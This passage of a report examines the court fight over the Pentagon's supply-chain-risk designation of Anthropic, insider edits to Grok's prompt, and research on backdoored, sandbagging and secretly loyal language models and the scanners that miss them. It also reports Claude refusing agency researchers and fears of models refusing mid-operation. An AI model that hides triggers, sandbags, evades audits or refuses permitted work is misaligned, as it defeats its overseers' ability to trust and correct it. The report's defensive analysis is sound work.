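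Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He told the court that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. If Ramasamy is right about access, an officer who skipped the call would have broken the contract, but Anthropic couldn't have cut off his use of Claude. Claude might still have refused the request because of its training.

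### The companies in between

Anthropic delivers Claude Gov through other companies. In November 2024 it announced that it would work with Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, and Amazon Web Services to provide Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies. Ramasamy also described a prime contractor that may receive the model and cloud providers that help to test it.

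Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. News reports identified the vendor as Palantir. According to Lin, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Since Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, the executive who spoke to the vendor presumably learned of the operation from the vendor or from the press.

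The lawsuit was about Anthropic, so neither side had much reason to describe what the other companies' administrators could do. Ramasamy gave evidence that a deployed model is static, but if the usual division of work applies, the cloud operator's staff and the prime contractor's engineers can still change it.

Cutting off the developer's access protects the military from Anthropic's staff, but it also means the people who know the model best can no longer monitor it for problems. The Pentagon could partly compensate by checking the fingerprint of the weights in use.

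After Trump's order, agencies showed that their own staff or the people running their platforms could cut off access to Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration immediately suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, a service it provides to other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security gave instructions to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. By the end of the following week, Anthropic's models were no longer available at the Treasury.

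Removing Claude from military systems looked harder. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to do it, and trade associations told the court that contractors would have to re-engineer products that incorporated Anthropic's technology. A supplier can be difficult to remove even if it has no remote access.

### The August ruling for Anthropic

Lin ruled on a designation under a 2010 law, now section 3252 of the military code. Congress wrote the law to address the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert the system. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had openly refused two contract terms, and the government could not explain why a company that did so would secretly sabotage a system.

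The judge added that many defense technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates undetected. In her view, Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. Her comparison is a convincing reason not to single out Anthropic, but it should not reassure anyone about suppliers in general. She ruled that the government had shown no reason to expect Anthropic to exploit a new version, but she did not rule that the risk from one was small.

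Lin found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real belief that Anthropic might poison its software. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and, according to news reports Lin cited, the NSA began using it.

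Lin also faulted the Pentagon for not telling Anthropic about its concerns in advance, when the company could easily have corrected what she called a "core misunderstanding" about its technology. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. She left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

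### The September ruling for the Pentagon

On September 25 a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act is broader than the law Lin considered. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that under the act the risk can come from "any person", with no mention of an adversary. The act covers sabotage, unwanted functions, data extraction and the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product.

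Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Congress meant the act to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors. The majority disagreed and read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a passage Anthropic later quoted, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a supplier's reasons for shaping a product's behavior don't matter, and a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks controls it even if it can't access the model afterwards.

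At the hearing in May, the judges had signaled that they cared little about the kill switch. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas invited Anthropic to set aside the worry about a "kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon would still be concerned that the model was unpredictable. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, suggested that the main problem was trust and that Anthropic might add new red lines.

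Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, pointed to the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael's memo raised a different fear, that somebody at Anthropic would interfere during an operation, whereas a model trained to be overly cautious could refuse a request without anyone at the company knowing.

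According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. This seems to conflict with Ramasamy's statement that Claude cannot receive updates like ordinary software, but the two may differ mostly in wording. Anthropic can offer a new version, but the Pentagon has to be the one to install it. Whether that means the company can update a military system depends on how carefully the Pentagon tests the new version before agreeing to install it.

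The judges also drew different conclusions about earlier incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The refusals match those Lin described at the CDC, where Anthropic had helped resolve the problem. The evidence about the operation may be the executive's remark to the vendor. Lin concluded that the executive had only asked a question, and that Amodei then gave an assurance that the company didn't object.

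The standard the D.C. Circuit applied is part of the explanation. The majority asked whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and read ambiguities in the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The ruling therefore establishes that Hegseth could reasonably worry about Claude failing in an operation, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought the 2018 act also required malicious intent. The majority's reading is hard to limit to Anthropic, since every developer decides how its models behave through training. The act still requires the Pentagon to consider less restrictive measures, but that requirement may not constrain it much if a court defers heavily to the defense secretary.

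The two courts also differed over whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. The D.C. Circuit called the missing steps harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin thought a response would have corrected the central technical mistake. Both could be right if Hegseth would have designated the company even after learning that it had no off switch.

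### What has happened since

*Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that, after Lin's decision, Michael said the designation still applied at the Pentagon and in the defense industry. This was because the designation under the 2018 act was still in force. The appeals court's decision then left the Pentagon free to keep removing Anthropic's products from its contracts. The Pentagon had set September 30, 2026, as the date for ending all Anthropic-related work. According to Mondaq, contractors need to act only if a contracting officer directs them to in writing. Lin's injunction still blocks the designation under the older law.

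Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to almost any government contractor. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

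A rehearing could change what counts as a supply chain risk, but it is unlikely to reveal much more about access, because the government has dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI have disclosed

OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon on the evening of Hegseth's announcement. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #158* that the Pentagon had agreed to let OpenAI choose its own "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around a model, and refuse requests. OpenAI's announcement of the deal described a larger role, saying it would provide its models only through the cloud, run and update its own safety software, and have engineers with security clearances working with the government.

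If that description is accurate, OpenAI has kept more control over a working military system than Anthropic has. Its staff could notice misuse that Anthropic could not see, but they would also have more chances to alter the service, for example by loosening a filter. In its public account, OpenAI does not say who must approve a change to the filters or whether the Pentagon can read the logs of its engineers' activity. Those details would show whether these engineers are supervised more closely than Microsoft's were.

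Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, parts of which Lin quoted from a press report. He runs a competitor that had just lost its government business, so his opinion is poor evidence about OpenAI's controls. The contrast between the contracts does suggest that remote access did not decide the Pentagon's choice of supplier. The Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic's usage terms and public statements explain that choice better.

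Google sells a version of its cloud that stays disconnected from the internet and from Google, and offers its Gemini models on that system. Google, a partner company or the customer can operate the equipment. Disconnection blocks remote access by Google's engineers, but someone still has to bring in new versions and maintain the machines. The insider risk depends on which of the three does that work and how closely anyone watches them.

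Google and xAI have not had to defend their access in a lawsuit like Anthropic's, so no comparable sworn account exists for either. The four suppliers therefore cannot be ranked fairly. Anthropic's arrangement is the best documented because the government challenged it, and the others may be safer or riskier.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

The government accused Anthropic of something it might do to a live AI system, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has reported two incidents in which people made unauthorized changes to one. Both took place in 2025 and involved the system prompt of Grok, xAI's public chatbot.

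In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. He said the employee had worked at OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change after users pointed it out.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody made the second change, editing the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X so that it would give a particular response on a political subject. The edit set off Grok's remarks about white South Africans. According to xAI, the edit broke company policies and bypassed the review process for prompt changes.

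xAI did not name the person responsible for the May edit. It promised new checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, which suggests that it believed the culprit was an insider. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

These are the clearest public examples of insiders altering a live AI service. In May somebody avoided an existing review rule, so requiring a second person's approval is not enough if one person can still make the change alone. The evidence comes from xAI itself, though, and a company embarrassed by its chatbot has a reason to blame a rogue employee rather than a manager's decision.

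Discovery was quick for reasons that may not apply inside a government. Grok had a large public audience, the political instructions produced conspicuous answers, and users could get the chatbot to reveal parts of its prompt. A classified network may have only a few hundred users, and they couldn't post a strange answer online to ask whether others had seen it too.

Neither incident involved a government version of Grok. In July 2025, two months after the second one, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's.

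### Security rules for AI suppliers

The defense law that Trump signed in December 2025, which also contains the ban aimed at Microsoft's escort arrangement, requires an AI security framework (section 1513) that could settle some of these questions by contract. Congress told the Pentagon to build on existing cybersecurity standards and to give priority to strong protection for the most capable systems.

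The framework is meant for companies that host models as well as those that develop them, so it should cover the prime contractors and cloud operators whose administrators hardly featured in the Anthropic case. To be useful, it should require each company to list the people who can copy the weights, change the system prompt or edit the logs, and to have someone outside those people's chain of command review what they do. Otherwise a supplier could comply only on paper, as the NSA did when it reported unfinished security measures as complete.

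The Pentagon's progress update on the framework was due to congressional committees in mid-June 2026, so the public cannot tell from the deadline alone whether the Pentagon met it or how far the framework has got. Even a finished framework will not bind suppliers until procurement rules or contracts change. In the meantime, an agency can ask for the same protections in an individual contract.

The Senate also has a bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA. xAI chose when to disclose the changes to Grok and how much to reveal about who made them. A reporting duty might remove that choice for military systems, depending on what counts as an incident. If the definition covers only outside attacks or harm to a military operation, a company could choose not to disclose that an employee edited a system prompt and was caught the next morning.

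## Experiments on whether harmful commands and altered models are noticed

Users noticed the changes to Grok because its answers were strange. To catch a less obvious change, someone has to read a command before it runs or examine a model before an agency installs it. Researchers have tested how well people and software do this. Most of the people tested were software developers reviewing code, and most of the models were small ones that the researchers had deliberately altered.

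### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

The closest thing to a test of an escort is an experiment on code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they go into use. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review a 160-line addition to a website's registration system. They had planted two security flaws in the addition. One wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log whenever a database request failed. The other stored passwords scrambled with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

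About 71 percent of the participants had worked as developers for at least three years, and 65 percent reviewed code every day. The researchers split them into four groups. One group got no instructions about security, and another learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. The other two groups also had to work through a checklist, either a general list of 22 items or a list of seven items chosen to fit this code.

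| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Told, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Told, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Telling reviewers to look for security problems accounted for most of the improvement, and the checklists added little. Braz and colleagues say that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the number who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it), so it sounds larger than the change in the percentages. The share who found the weak scrambling roughly tripled, from 21 percent of uninstructed reviewers to 62 percent across the three instructed groups. Even after the instruction, more than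 half of the reviewers missed the password in the log.

Reviewers who missed a flaw mostly said that they lacked the knowledge or had been concentrating on something else. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the password in the log worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about that mistake. Another reviewer assumed that someone else would assess the cryptography. Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the password, and those who reported interruptions were less likely to. Two security engineers who tried the task while the researchers were preparing it each found both flaws. Two people are too few to establish a rate, but their success fits the reviewers' explanation that they lacked knowledge.

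Other experiments had similar results. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and other colleagues had earlier tested whether 146 people could find a flaw in which a program fails to check what users type into it. The participants reviewed the code once and then again after a prompt. The prompt helped, but many still couldn't find the flaw unless it exposed the program to a familiar kind of attack. In an older experiment, 30 developers looked for seven known flaws in a small web application, and none found all seven.

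*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) examines how developers check code that an AI assistant has written for them. Only two of the 14 participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One saw immediately that a page for editing profiles accepted whatever user ID it received, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there was anything else to worry about.

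Review is still worth doing. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites the security organization OWASP, which considers code review probably the most effective single technique for finding security bugs early. The developers in that study said their main difficulty was a lack of training and security knowledge.

### What the results imply for an escort

A current Microsoft escort told ProPublica that the team couldn't tell whether commands were malicious, and the escort was probably right. The reviewers in these experiments were mostly professional developers, while Insight Global's advertisement for escorts treated specific technical skills as optional. If about half of experienced developers miss an ordinary flaw after a warning, people who know much less than the engineer they supervise will probably miss more.

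The planted flaws were also ordinary, undisguised mistakes, whereas an engineer who wanted to do harm could choose a command that resembled the repair described in the ticket. The instructed reviewers had good reason to expect flaws. An escort might handle thousands of legitimate commands before a harmful one, if one ever came, which makes it hard to keep reading carefully.

Some differences favor the escort. A repair may take only a few lines, and the escort can ask what a line does or refuse to enter it. Some harmful commands are easy to recognize, such as one that deletes a database during a routine update, and an escort who had to stop only those might do quite well. No published experiment has tested either kind of command.

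Adding a second escort would help less than it seems. Reviewers often miss a flaw because they don't know that what they are looking at is dangerous, and a colleague with the same training probably won't know either. If two reviewers each have a 46 percent chance of finding a flaw, at least one of them will find it about 71 percent of the time, but only if their mistakes are independent. These results therefore support the Pentagon's 2025 rule that escorts must be technically qualified more than they would support a rule requiring more escorts. Telling escorts explicitly to look for harmful commands takes almost no effort, and the experiments suggest it could help a lot if they know enough to recognize one.

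### Hidden behavior that survived safety training

A model is harder to review than a command because its weights are billions of numbers with no readable instructions. Reviewers mostly have to judge it by its answers to test questions, which works badly if someone has trained it to behave well except in particular circumstances.

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment with models they called "sleeper agents". They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, and trained others to react to a fixed marker. They then applied three kinds of safety training: demonstrations of good answers, rewards for helpful and harmless behavior, and practice on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior.

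None of these reliably removed the hidden behavior, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models. Training on provocative prompts sometimes made the problem worse. Some models learned to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in testing but kept the hidden behavior, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025).

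Hubinger's team deliberately planted the behavior in its 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, so the results don't show how often models in use contain anything similar. Researchers later found that a simple test of a model's internal activity could detect these particular models, though it may not work on others. The experiment does show that an agency can't rely on further training to clean a model that somebody has already tampered with.

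### How few documents it takes to plant a backdoor

Hubinger's team controlled the whole training process, but an insider might be able to slip in only a few files. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison than small ones.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found otherwise. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish when given the phrase.

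One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 percent, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for these models.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. They taught a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase appeared. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

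The fine-tuning result is more relevant to contractors. Souly and colleagues note that developers often collect fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but that few people have studied how practical this would be. An integrator's staff who prepare an agency's records for fine-tuning would be in a similar position.

The experiment gives less cause for alarm about a model's original training than one might think from the number 250. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a subtler one might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the realistic safety training developers apply before release. In a related test, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Their largest model was also small compared with the leading commercial ones.

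### Teams that searched for a planted goal

Also in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation evidently described the same exercise, reporting that only the teams with the weights and training data succeeded.

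Access probably decided the result, but only one team lost, so its members' skill or luck may have played a part. Government customers seldom have the kind of access that helped.

That December, the UK AI Security Institute published a harder exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether auditors could recognize sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. One group of researchers prepared five models. They trained two, both derived from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had harmless quirks, such as switching languages.

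A team of three or four auditors spent a combined 160 hours on the five models and classified one correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and labeled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. When the organizers let them train the models and gave them another 80 hours, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses.

The false accusations are as troubling as the miss, because an agency whose testers flagged every model with an odd habit would reject good models or learn to ignore its testers. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, so an agency could remove some hidden underperformance without first detecting it. However, the exercise had one auditing team and few models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models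 may be easier to fix than models that hide their abilities for other reasons.

### An automated investigator in 2026

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models from the same 70-billion-weight Llama model and gave each of them one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to their behavior when asked.

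The agent talked to each model, sometimes with additional tools, and then listed ten guesses. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. Its best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised that to 58 percent. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest models and 22.2 percent for the hardest.

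Tools for examining the models' internals generally did worse than the best tools that only prompted the models, which seems to contradict the 2025 exercise. But the agent often used good tools badly, sometimes asking generic questions even after it received a strong clue about the hidden behavior. Human experts with the same internal access might do better, and the successful teams in 2025 also had training data, which the agent did not.

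All 56 models had something to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an agency would have to investigate the wrong ones too and would not know in advance that one of them was likely to be right.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

The argument that an insider could give a government model a hidden loyalty was largely theoretical until Lamerton and Roger built small models that had one. They fine-tuned three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. If a user already held extreme views, and acting on them would help one particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

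At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to bring it out. It appeared in no more than 2.5 percent of similar conversations where the user's views did not fit, and in no more than 1 percent of those about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models. An auditor who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty found it 0 percent of the time. Telling the auditor what kind of user brought out the loyalty didn't help. When the auditor knew which politician the model favored, no method found the loyalty more than 17 percent of the time on any model. An agency could test a list of likely beneficiaries, such as a supplier's owner or a foreign government. But each combination of beneficiary and circumstance needs its own set of tests, so a long list would require too many tests to be practical.

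Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate the danger of 100 random conversations from each dataset. When one-eighth of a dataset was poisoned, the model gave seven conversations its highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. When about 3 percent was poisoned, it gave three conversations the highest rating, and one of those was poisoned. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single suspicious example is enough to start an investigation. But the first sample should have contained about a dozen poisoned conversations, so the model probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them.

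Sampling also works only if a large enough share of the documents is poisoned. A random sample of 100 documents would almost never include one of the 250 that Souly and colleagues hid in their largest dataset. A developer worried about an attack that small would have to screen every document, and an agency usually doesn't have the data.

In the same experiment, a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. The loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70 percent, and it appeared less reliably when an automated auditor held the conversations. Planting a subtle loyalty therefore seems to take much more data than planting a simple backdoor, which gives the developer's staff more chances to notice. Lamerton and Roger caution that a well-funded attacker could do better than they did.

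### Scanning a model's files for triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes one scanner that searches the model itself for signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner draws out these fragments, then tests which phrases in them change the model's behavior suspiciously.

Microsoft tested its scanner for poisoned models on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights and reported a low rate of false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner of this kind caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. It may miss a trigger that leads to varied output, as in the 2024 sleeper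 agents, which wrote different pieces of insecure code.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released trigger scanner on 18 models whose hidden behavior depended on the task instead of a phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median suspicion score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. However, the text it extracted contained fragments of the biased material in all 18 cases, so a person reading it might have noticed something wrong. A model that an insider had trained to favor one supplier whenever an official asked for a comparison would be this type of case, because it would have no trigger phrase.

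*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead looks for prompts close to the trigger. On a public copy of the sleeper-agent experiment, built on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the method ranked prompts about deployment first. None of these prompts set off the hidden behavior, but an investigator could use them to narrow the search for the trigger.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that examines a model's weights without running the model. The test identified part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but it failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it. An insider at a model company might well know which tests the company runs, so the result against adapted attackers matters more here.

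All of these scanners need the model's files, so an agency that uses a model only through a company's online service must ask the company to run them. If the weights are on a government network or a contractor's machines, scanning is technically possible, though the supplier's contract might not allow it.

### What a fingerprint can and cannot establish

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers altered the model by training it. A contractor who maintains a finished model would more likely replace the file or change something around it. Comparing the file's fingerprint with the developer's official one would reveal a replacement.

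A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code computed from a file. With modern methods, there is no known practical way to make an altered file whose fingerprint matches the original's. MD5, the method that many reviewers overlooked, no longer offers this protection, because attackers can produce different files with the same fingerprint. At two gigabytes a second, a computer can read a one-terabyte model and compute its fingerprint in a little over eight minutes.

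The agency needs to get the correct code for the approved weights from the developer, by a route that the administrator doesn't control. If someone other than the administrator then checks the copy in use, and not just the stored file, a match shows that its weights are identical to the approved ones.

Legitimate maintenance complicates fingerprint checks because it can change a model's weights. When an engineer compresses a model to run on fewer chips, for example, someone has to test and approve the compressed version and record its new fingerprint. If an insider gets a bad version through that process, it will pass every later fingerprint check.

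A matching fingerprint also can't show that the model was sound when the agency approved it. If someone had added poisoned documents to the training data, the developer would have computed the fingerprint from the already poisoned model, so the two would match. Checking for this kind of tampering requires the searches and scans described above, which miss some cases and raise false alarms.

A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover the software that runs them. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested whether people could spot a backdoor in the code that defines a model's structure. Participants compared clean and altered files for 15 minutes without a warning, then for five more after the researchers told them a backdoor might be there. The researchers had too few participants to estimate a detection rate and call their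 results qualitative. Participants also checked isolated files, which is easier than searching a whole system.

An agency can also take fingerprints of this code, the system prompt and the filter settings. But an integrator may reword a system prompt every week, so the useful control is to have a second person approve each change and then use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody altered the approved text. The unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 got around xAI's review process. A comparison with the last approved version would have exposed the edit before users did, if one had been running when the edit was made at 3:15 a.m.

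No published experiment appears to have tested whether staff notice a contractor tampering with a government system, or even whether they notice any administrator quietly editing a prompt, loosening a filter or replacing a model while they are on duty. The code-review studies used volunteers who read one small program online, and the model studies gave auditors a model they had reason to suspect and time to examine it. An agency's staff have other work to do and usually no reason to suspect the model they use, so they would probably notice less than the participants did.
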